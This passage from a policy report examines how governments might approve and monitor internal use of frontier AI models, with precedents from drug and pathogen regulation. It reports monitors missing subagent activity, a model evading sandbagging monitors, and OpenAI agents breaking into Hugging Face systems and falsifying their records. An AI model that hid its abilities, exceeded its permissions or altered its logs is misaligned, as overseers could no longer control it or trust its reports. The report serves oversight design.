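Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for companies that report to regulators, but most of the evidence they ask for would also belong in an application for approval. They want a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and they divide it into means, motive and opportunity.

Means are what the model can do. The developer would test how well it carries out AI research, breaks into computers and recognises that it is being tested. The argument that a model is too weak to do harm is the one most likely to fail as models improve. A model may also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to hide its abilities in this way, could evade even monitors designed to catch it.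 Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview included checks for this behaviour.

Developers study motive by putting the model in situations where it appears able to misbehave unobserved. They can also report cases where it cheated on tasks or tried to act without authorisation.

Opportunity depends on the model's permissions. The application would list who can use the model, which systems it can read or change, and what it can do without a person's consent. Stix and colleagues suggest, for example, limiting the share of critical code that a model can write on its own.

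Opportunity also depends on monitoring, and an application would need to give more than an overall figure for how much activity is monitored. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, by the company's own count. Yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the internal monitors and found that they missed the work of subagents (agents that another agent calls on for help). The application should state which activities go unmonitored and how often the monitors catch misbehaviour planted by testers. METR found that monitors caught an average of 52% of attempts without access to the model's reasoning and 80% with it.

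Many monitors also check actions only after they happen. For the most dangerous permissions, officials could require the software to hold an action until somebody has checked it.

The applicant would also have to specify who may switch the model off. Clymer and colleagues want a plan for restricting agents' access when something looks suspicious and shutting them down if necessary. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm. An applicant could name people who are always on duty and can stop the model without asking the team that wants its results. Stix and colleagues mention the control of nuclear weapons, which requires two people to act together, as a pattern for access to models. Requiring two people makes sense for granting a dangerous permission, but one person should be able to withdraw it.

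Delaney and colleagues would require a company to argue that using its model internally is not meaningfully more dangerous than the AI systems already available to the public. This would be a poor standard for approval, because it would become easier to meet whenever any company released a more dangerous model.

### From a company's decision to a government's

Most proposals for checks before internal use leave the decision to the company. Stix and colleagues give the most detailed procedure:

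1. The company decides in advance which test results would require which precautions.
2. An internal team tests the model, above all for scheming, and writes a report.
3. A separate board decides whether the company may use the model. If it agrees, it also decides who may use the model and for what.
4. The team enforces these limits, and the board reviews how staff and other AI systems are using the model.

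The board could consist of independent experts. Stix and colleagues suggest that once models become a matter of national security, government officials could sit on it instead, or agencies could "vet and veto certain decisions". The procedure they propose for companies could then become government approval with little change to the paperwork.

Acharya and Delaney, two researchers connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a smaller role for government and do not suggest that officials should be able to refuse internal use. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, they recommend stronger security, modelled partly on nuclear and biological research, and want the US government to test more internal systems so that it learns more about them. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they add that companies should have to disclose their most capable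 internal models and that government testers should see models earlier.

Clymer and colleagues drew up their recommendations after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. They start from a 2024 statement in which international scientists said that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement did not define meaningful approval, so an employee who clicks "yes" to every request might satisfy its wording. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that developers understand how their models are trained and tested, even when AI does much of the work, and notice if agents misuse computing power. They say developers should also quickly tell their governments about new dangers and protect their software against theft by people or AI if AI could rapidly improve itself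 to a catastrophic level.

Requiring a government's agreement would make a refusal harder to reverse, because a company can overrule or replace its own board but cannot replace a regulator. Stix and colleagues cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board as a warning.

The criteria would also have to become more exact. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company that wants to act responsibly can work with a rough threshold, but if it could be fined, it will want to know exactly when it has to apply for approval.

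Officials would also need more time than the company's own staff, who have watched the model develop. They could hardly match Anthropic's 24-hour review unless they already knew the company's systems and could study the model during training.

The effect on testing is harder to predict. Companies would probably test more if they had to convince someone outside the company. But while a company wants to find the faults in a model it plans to use itself, needing permission also gives it a reason not to look too hard.

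### Drug approval and a product that keeps changing

Many people who propose government approval for AI have drug regulation in mind. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how well the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration holds. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. They find that such a system works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

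Drug regulators approve a molecule that stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so they can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI developer can retrain a model or connect it to new software, and it may be unclear whether the changed model counts as a new product. If the model changes every week, tests of one version are only indirect evidence about the next.

Regulators also know where to look for most of the harm a drug can do. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. AI has no comparable indicators of catastrophic risk, and testers tend to try situations that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests used before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

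A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves clinics and outside scientists, and the regulator has the drug on file. But an AI company can test a model, dislike the result and change the model the same day without telling anyone outside the company.

Other conditions look more favourable. Few companies can build frontier models, so a regulator could know them all. Drug companies have a reason to keep their regulator's trust because they will need approval for their next product. AI companies would have the same reason, since they would need approval again within months.

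Carpenter and Ezell, writing about frontier AI in general, consider enforcement and the lack of established risk indicators the greatest obstacles. For internal use, changes to the model seem just as serious a problem, since no customers need the company to keep a version stable.

They do not conclude that approval is impossible. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they had gone on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, as testing methods improved. They also point out that the law helps define what regulators approve, through categories such as "investigational new drug". A law on internal use could likewise specify whether officials approve versions of a model, important changes to it, or its permissions.

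### One model, 20 updates

Suppose officials have approved a model for internal use, and the developer then updates it 20 times in a quarter, about once every four and a half days. Each update increases the number of difficult research tasks the model can complete by 2%. If it could complete 200 out of 1,000 tasks at the start, it can complete 297 after the last update, an increase of 49%. Suppose also that each review takes 30 days, the maximum in Trump's voluntary scheme.

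If officials have to approve every version, they will have six or seven reviews open at a time, and staff will always be using a version about a month old. An update that corrects a dangerous tendency will also have to wait a month. If officials could work as fast as Anthropic did, the delay would fall to a day, but they would still have to do 20 reviews a quarter for a single model. Kwon and Casper note that companies also adapt one model for different purposes. Three variants would require 60 reviews a quarter.

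Suppose the law requires approval only for material changes, defined as improvements of at least 10%. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never has to apply, because each update improves the model by only 2%. If it has to compare each version with the last one that officials approved, the fifth update reaches the threshold with a gain of 10.4%, as do the tenth, fifteenth and twentieth. These four reviews start 23 days apart and take 30 days each, so at least one is always open from the fifth update on.

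Officials could instead approve a fixed set of permissions. For example, the model may propose changes to code but not make them. It has no internet access, can use a limited amount of computation for experiments each week, and cannot alter its monitors. The company can then make all 20 updates without a new application. If it decides during the quarter to let the model start large training runs, it has to apply once.

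| What officials approve | Reviews in the quarter | Effect on staff | What can change without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version | 20 | Always about a month behind | Nothing |
| Gains of 10% over the previous version | 0 | No delay | The model becomes 49% better at the tasks |
| Gains of 10% over the last approved version | 4 | Frequent delays | Gains below 10%, and abilities the test does not cover |
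| A fixed set of permissions | 1 | A delay only for the new permission | Any ability, within the same permissions |

### Material changes or fixed permissions

The 10% rule looks precise only because the example has a single test. A real update might make a model slightly worse at research but much better at breaking into computers, and someone would have to decide whether the change was material.

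Delaney and colleagues use broader criteria. They call for a closer look at any system that is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out. If the old safety case no longer holds, the company has 14 days to update it. Quarterly reports are meant to catch small changes that add up, but in the example the report would arrive only after the model had become 49% better.

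Sources disagree even about how to treat the addition of a single tool. Delaney and colleagues count it as a minor change, whereas the EU's Code of Practice gives access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require a new report. A program that starts training runs matters far more than a calculator. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the abilities of frontier systems depend on their instructions, tools and surroundings. A company can therefore change what a model can do without retraining it.

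Permissions are easier to define. Access-control software either lets a model change production code or does not, and it can record when somebody alters the setting. The EPA's limits on trials of new chemicals work similarly, although a chemical, unlike an AI model, also stays the same.

That difference is the main weakness of approving permissions alone. A better model can do more harm with the same access, and may be able to get access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents, for example, never had permission to use the internet. Officials who approve a list of permissions assume that the company can enforce it, and that assumption becomes a little less safe with each update.

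The list also has to say how closely people supervise the model. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic found the model unusually reliable in testing and early use, so it often gave the model more freedom to act than earlier models had and involved people less often. A rule that covered only access to computer systems would miss the reduced supervision.

Approval of permissions would work better with a limit on the model's ability. The company would run a fixed set of tests on every update, and the approval would lapse if the model scored too far above the version officials had examined or if the monitors caught less of its planted misbehaviour. With a limit of 25%, the model in the example would need a new review at the twelfth update. Counting the application to start training runs, there would be two reviews in the quarter instead of 20. Staff could keep using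 the eleventh version during the new review.

This arrangement still depends on tests that a model might deliberately fail, and it leaves much of the work until after approval, when companies have less reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that drug companies owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had met only 26 of 85 commitments.

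## What a regulator would have to monitor

A company that needs permission for a training run could start the run without telling anyone. It could also use a model internally without permission, or get permission and then ignore the conditions. An approval requirement therefore depends on officials having some way to detect violations.

A large training run is much easier to notice than internal use. The run of 10^26 operations in the worked example occupies 100,000 chips for a month. Suppose the company then runs 1,000 copies of a finished model with 200 billion parameters as agents, each producing 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, the agents need a total of 2 × 10^16 operations a second. Fifty chips could supply that at the efficiency assumed for training. Chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, but even at a tenth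 of that efficiency, 500 chips, or 0.5% of the company's cluster, would be enough.

Agents that do AI research also need chips for their experiments, so automating research on a large scale would use more of the company's cluster. But the company's human researchers were already running experiments there, and an observer outside the building can't tell whether humans or agents are running them.

### Reports by developers

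The easiest way for a regulator to find out about a training run is to make the developer report it. The United States came close to requiring this when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register. Every quarter, companies would have had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about security, who held the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

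This would have given officials advance notice of most large runs, but not all. A company that filed its report on 15 April and decided a week later to start a month-long run could have finished before the next report was due on 15 July. The plan also did not list internal use among the topics the bureau would ask about.

The bureau collected answers once, through a compulsory survey in January 2024. The permanent rule was still a proposal that November, according to its page in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule. A further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions they had taken under the old order that conflicted with the new policy.

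For internal use, the most specific proposal is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Its proposed reports would cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting by selling limited access to its research model. The paper sorts the information into four categories and discusses the risks of disclosing each.

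| Category | What the company would disclose | Risk of disclosure | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on tests of AI research, share of computation they use | Rivals learn about a new model early and may rush to automate their own research | Publish summaries or wait before publishing; give details to regulators |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human steering, how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Rivals copy the company's methods; critics object to weak supervision | General descriptions for the public, details for trusted reviewers |
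| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misalignment | Attackers, or misaligned models, learn how to evade the monitors | Redact the public version and transfer the rest securely |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment, which may discourage a company from examining itself closely | Confidential reviews |

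Charnock and colleagues want a new report after every significant change, and at least every 90 days. They did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

Their safeguards do more to keep information from competitors than to ease the company's fear of the regulator. They concede that confidentiality cannot stop officials from finding a company's practices inadequate. The company has even more to lose by being frank if the same officials also decide whether it may use its model.

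They also acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check a report without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. This seems too optimistic. In August, Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was more reassuring than the private version of the same document, even though no permission depended on the figure.

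### Identity checks by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may know about a large training run before any official does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using that knowledge for oversight. The idea comes from banking law, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities, find out who really owns a company and report suspicious activity.

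Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already have the usage figures they need to estimate the size of a training run. In the worked example, a chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cloud company cannot see how efficiently its customer is using the chips, but to be safe it could assume that they run at their theoretical maximum. On that assumption, the customer would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after 28 million chip-hours.

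Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computation than a frontier developer or at least as much. The cloud company would keep records and report customers that matched a profile set by the government, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

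A customer could avoid the checks by splitting its work. If it bought 25 million chip-hours from each of three cloud companies, none would see it cross 28 million, but the total would be enough for the run. People did the same with bank deposits when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Cloud companies could compare their customer lists, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Splitting the work would make training harder, though, because training works best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips.

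The scheme has a larger gap when a company owns its chips, as Google does. Egan and Heim thought such companies might keep similar records of their own computing, though the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. A company monitoring itself is also a much weaker check than a supplier monitoring a customer.

The proposal offers little for monitoring internal use. Egan and Heim did not include the running of finished models in its scope, and cloud companies often cannot tell what a customer is computing. Some sell a service designed to make it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

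Banking history also suggests that a reporting law achieves little without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on preventing financial crime. A scheme for AI would cost far less, since only a few customers buy enough computing power to be covered.

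The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes a proposed rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

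A stricter rule with a narrower purpose took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H100 chips. At the efficiency in the worked example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the government evidently believes that companies can carry out these checks far below the scale of a frontier training run.

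A bill in Congress would also let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). None of these measures requires cloud companies to report an American developer's training run.

### Chips and electricity

A chip register would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Unlike customer checks, it would also cover companies that own their chips, and it could reveal a large cluster before its first run. New chips would be fairly easy to register, because few companies make them. It would be harder to register chips already in use and to track chips that owners sell or move without reporting it.

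The November rule creates something similar by letting exporters send advanced chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new licence if they report the shipments. But officials could learn from a register that a company had 100,000 chips and still not know whether it was using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Electricity use has the same limitation. An H100 chip can draw up to 700 watts, so the cluster in the worked example needs 70 megawatts even without cooling. The electricity company knows about a customer of that size, and officials could ask for its records at little cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run in 2023. Only a minority contained chips for AI, and nobody knew exactly how many.

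This method becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If 6,250 chips can do what used to take 100,000, they need less than 5 megawatts and can't be picked out from hundreds of ordinary data centres. The 500 chips that run the agents in the earlier example need only 0.35 megawatts, which is too little to stand out even on the company's own electricity bill.

### Checking what the chips compute

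Technical methods could in principle show what a cluster is doing without revealing the company's code. The simplest rely on how the chips are connected and how much data they exchange. Chips that train a model together have to share results constantly, whereas small groups of chips can answer questions separately. Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that network traffic might distinguish training from answering questions, but left this to future research.

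A more ambitious method is "proof of training". The developer saves snapshots of the model throughout the run, along with the data and settings it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation and checks whether it leads to the next snapshot.

Suppose the developer saves 1,000 snapshots and has falsified the records for 10% of the intervals between them. An inspector who checks five intervals has a 41% chance of finding a false one, and one who checks 30 has a 96% chance. Repeating the training for 30 intervals takes 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 operations, that would occupy 5,000 chips for about 17 days.

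Small rounding differences between chips mean the repeated result may not match exactly. The inspector has to decide how much difference to accept, and a dishonest developer might exploit that margin. The method can also confirm only the run that the developer reported. To rule out a second, secret run, the inspector would have to account for every chip's time.

When Egan and Heim wrote, proof of training was still only a concept, and nobody had explored an equivalent for finished models. Making a law depend on either would be risky. Under the November rule, companies have to find out who owns their customers, which is much easier than proving what a chip has computed.

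### Records of internal use

Once a company is using a model internally, the company's own records are the best evidence of what the model does. These can show which model ran, what it had access to, which commands it gave and whether a person approved them. If officials have approved a fixed set of permissions, they can compare that set with the record of permissions granted.

The records are useful only if the models cannot change them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records during the Hugging Face break-in. A law could require companies to store these records on a separate system that no model can write to except through the logging software. Even then, the records would not cover a model running on a machine that was not connected to the logging system.

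Inspectors would also have far too much to read. The 1,000 agents in the example produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day, or roughly 3.2 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 27,000 people. Inspectors would have to rely on AI tools to choose what to read, and the investigators in the OpenAI case found that such tools were often unreliable.

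It would be more realistic for officials to read a random sample of the records, plus every alarm and every change to a model's permissions, than to read them all. They could also plant misbehaviour to see whether the company's monitors catch it.

### Inspectors inside the company

An inspector based at an AI company, like the government inspectors at American nuclear plants, could see alarms as they arrive and how staff respond. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a cyber test continue after an alarm. An inspector could have found out the same day.

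AI models would be harder to inspect than nuclear reactors in some ways. A reactor stays in one place, and engineers broadly agree on which temperatures and pressures are dangerous. An AI company can move a model to another data centre in hours, and no measurement shows how close a model is to escaping control. An inspector would often have to judge a model's behaviour and then defend that judgement against people who know the model better.

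AI companies have already let outsiders examine their internal systems voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues report that METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI also let the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them. These examples show that outside examination can be useful, but the companies decided when to allow it. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry, as METR did, that criticizing a company might lead it to refuse future access.

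### How many people this would take

When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed its thresholds. Few, if any, existing models had been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. The number of companies has probably grown since. If training computation kept growing at least fourfold a year, a company whose largest run took 5 × 10^24 operations in September 2024 would have passed 10^26 by December 2026.

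Written reports would take companies little time. The bureau expected its rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

Inspection takes more people. METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, and covered only one subject. Repeating it every quarter at 15 companies would take about 36 full-time staff, each working 46 weeks a year.

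An inspector who worked only office hours would miss a lot. OpenAI's agents found the Hugging Face credentials on a Friday and broke into the company's systems over the next three days. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so one post at each of 15 companies would take about 75. The 36-person assessment team would bring the total to about 111.

For comparison, Egan and Heim report that the 2024 US budget gave $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which enforces the rules against money laundering, including funding for 350 staff. At the same cost per person, 111 people would cost about $73 million a year, roughly half the cost of renting the chips for one run of 10^26 operations.

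This estimate leaves out the tests before approval, and the government might have to pay more to compete with AI companies for staff, but companies well behind the frontier would hardly need someone on duty at night. Money would probably be less of an obstacle than finding a hundred people who understand these systems and have no financial interest in the companies that build them.

### Whistleblowers

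Employees may be the only people who can reveal secret internal use of a model, because they can see what the company has left out of its records. Protecting them costs the government very little. California requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns and to update them monthly on the investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law when they compared the two states' laws in January.

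But California's protection covers employees who work on safety risks. An engineer who works on speeding up training may notice AI agents starting runs without permission, and might not be protected for reporting it. It would make sense for an approval law to protect anyone who reports unapproved activity, whatever their job.

Employees also have to understand that they are seeing something illegal, and they may still fear for their careers. Egan and Heim suggested paying rewards for information, as the United States does for reports of money laundering, which might help offset that fear. A clear rule about what needs approval would help employees identify violations, because a missing permit is easier to recognise than a vague failure to manage risk.

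### What monitoring could damage

Officials who monitor AI companies would learn the companies' trade secrets. A report on a planned run reveals when a company expects its next model, and details of how it uses AI in training could save a rival months of work. The bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act would have prohibited publishing it unless the president decided that secrecy was contrary to the national defence, which protects a company from its competitors more than from its own government.

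An office that held the locations of every large cluster, the security plans for each and the known weaknesses of the monitors would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Officials could reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive records at the company and reading them there. The regulator would keep only a digital fingerprint of each of these files, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it.

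Researchers would lose some privacy too. Records of internal use can include every question an engineer asks a model, along with bad ideas and personal remarks. They might include a question about how to report the company to the regulator. The employer can often read these records already, but the government would then be able to read them too, and it has different powers. Companies could replace names with code numbers and reveal the names only during the investigation of a serious incident, though colleagues might still recognise each other from the work.

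These harms are smaller for training approvals, because chip-hours, cluster sizes and customer names reveal little about what individual researchers are doing. Monitoring internal use is more intrusive, and how much more depends on what needs approval. If a company needs permission for every use of a new model, inspectors have to look at everyday work to find violations. If it needs permission only to let a model change production systems or start training runs, inspectors can check access settings, alarms and the record of runs, and mostly leave engineers' conversations alone.

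## Pathogen registration and gain-of-function review as precedents

In the United States, scientists need the government's permission for some kinds of research even if they never plan to sell the results. A laboratory needs it before acquiring Ebola virus, for example, just as an AI developer might one day need it before starting a large training run.

The United States oversees dangerous pathogens through two separate systems. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, and it applies to every laboratory, however it is funded. The other system reviews gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or dangerous. This review works mainly through conditions on federal funding, so laboratories with only private money can largely avoid it.

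### How the Select Agent Program works

In a 1996 law, Congress required the US health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. After somebody mailed anthrax spores in autumn 2001, Congress passed stricter laws. The National Academies report that the PATRIOT Act barred "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents. A 2002 law led to the present system, which covers possession and use as well as transfers.

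The list contains pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. It includes Ebola virus, the plague bacterium, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. Agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, such as anthrax and smallpox, are classed as Tier 1.

An institution that wants to work with a listed agent has to register. It describes its buildings, names the agents and the people who will have access to them, and explains what work they will do and where. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which covers only the work described. The institution typically has to renew its registration every three years. It also has to apply for an amendment to add a laboratory room, work with another agent or change the aims of its research.

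The FBI searches electronic records on everyone who will have access to the pathogens. The search can reveal legal bars, such as a conviction or unlawful residence in the country, but not what a person with a clean record intends to do.

Once an institution has registered, most experiments need no separate permission. The exceptions are three kinds of "restricted experiments", which need prior approval. The first is making a listed agent resistant to a drug, if this could make the disease harder to control and the agent is not known to acquire the resistance naturally. The second is making DNA with the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, and the third is creating hybrids of the virus that causes COVID-19 and the earlier SARS virus.

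A laboratory can ask the program to exclude a weakened strain from the rules. If the program agrees, it publishes the decision so that others can use the strain too. Small amounts of some toxins are also exempt. Florida State University's *2025 Biological Safety Committee November Minutes* (2025) record that four of its laboratories held too little tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, to fall under the rules.

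The Federal Select Agent Program published its latest annual report in September 2025, with figures for 2024.

| Part of the system | Figures for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registration | 230 institutions at the end of the year; 7 new applications approved |
| Vetting of individuals | 8,902 people with approval at the end of the year; 18 people refused during it |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Amendments to registrations | 960 approved |
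| Transfers | 231 approved |
| Restricted experiments | 2 requests, both approved |
| Exclusions | 1 request, refused |
| Sanctions | No suspensions or revocations; 1 institution referred for possible fines; FBI notified of 14 matters |

Registration with the Federal Select Agent Program can take years. One of the seven applications it approved in 2024 dated from 2019, although an applicant that is still building its laboratory may cause some of the delay. The program reports on inspections faster. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days, and it tells laboratories about serious dangers immediately.

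An institution with serious problems can agree to a corrective plan and work under close supervision. The program can also suspend or revoke its registration, though suspensions are rare. According to *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*, by the campaign group Judicial Watch, officials suspended one institution's registration in February 2021 after a four-day inspection found failings in security, biosafety, training, record keeping and the handling of restricted experiments. The group obtained the suspension letter with the institution's name blacked out.

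Individuals can face criminal charges. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines and ended up with a record that threatened his hopes of a military career.

### Research costs and laboratory accidents

Scientists worried early on that these rules would hold back useful work. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* cites a warning by the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so make society more vulnerable. The government shared some of this concern, and the executive order that created Tier 1, which CustomsMobile reproduces, mentions fears that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

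In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the effect of the 2001 and 2002 laws by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after them. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* reports that the cost of this research, in funding per published paper, rose roughly two- to fivefold, and that the laws restricted international collaboration. The change for anthrax was larger. Casman told The Scientist, for its article *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and 3 afterwards.

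Yet the total number of papers grew after 2002, as did the number of researchers and institutions working on both pathogens. Funding for biodefence also rose sharply after the anthrax letters. New laboratories spend much of their early money on buildings, equipment and training, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen somewhat even without the new laws. The study is good evidence that a field can grow under strict registration, but it cannot separate the effect of the rules on papers per dollar from the effect of rapid expansion.

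The program reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in registered laboratories since 2003, and that no member of the public is known to have fallen ill. This record is reassuring about ordinary accidents but less so about rare disasters. Even if the chance of a serious outbreak were 10% each year, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance of going 22 years without one.

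Smaller accidents are common. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, a term that covers any exposure of a worker, such as a needle stick or a bite from an infected animal. None made anyone ill. It also received nine reports of losses and none of theft. One institution found its missing material, and the other eight losses were due to faulty records.

Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patients' samples, accounted for 190 of the 273 releases and 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards. Staff there may learn only from the test result that they have been handling a select agent. Registration does little to protect them, because they had no reason to register beforehand. An AI developer could be in a similar position if it trained a model that seemed too ordinary to need approval and discovered a dangerous ability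 only later.

### Gain-of-function policy from 2014 to 2026

Supporters of gain-of-function research hope it will show which natural mutations to watch for. In two studies published in 2012, for example, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The researchers identified mutations that might let the virus spread between people, but they also produced a virus that could be very dangerous if it escaped, and results that others could misuse.

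GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how the government paused funding in autumn 2014 for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review framework. The department's agencies had to refer a proposal to it before funding work that they expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

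By July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had referred only four projects. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by an older policy on research open to misuse.

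The number may be low because few experiments were dangerous enough to need review, or because the definition was too narrow. Researchers could also avoid review, since NIH's institute for infectious diseases lets them remove the part of a proposal that would require it. The framework therefore probably changed some experiments that never appeared in its statistics.

Biosafety advocates found the framework secretive and too narrow. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that almost nobody outside the process knew who the reviewers were. It also reports that the government's biosecurity advisers wanted a broader definition and a stricter search for safer ways to answer the same scientific questions. GAO, the audit agency, raised similar concerns in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). It found that the policy did not make clear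 how the department reviewed proposals, and that gaps might let risky research go ahead without proper oversight.

A broader policy came in May 2024. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024) describes it as a compromise. It required special review for more studies, but was narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists feared would complicate work on cold viruses and other low-risk pathogens. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called it a very big step forward.

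President Trump replaced review with a suspension a year later. His May 2025 executive order told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, according to PolicyRisk. NIH suspended the affected projects in June, but the White House missed its own deadline for the policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

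The new rules appeared in July 2026, about 14 months after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires a review of research that might turn into it. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces a system built around a limited list of pathogens with one based on the possible consequences of the work. Seven outcomes count under the new system, including making an agent more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment, but only if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society.

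A project goes through several checks:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could fall under the policy.
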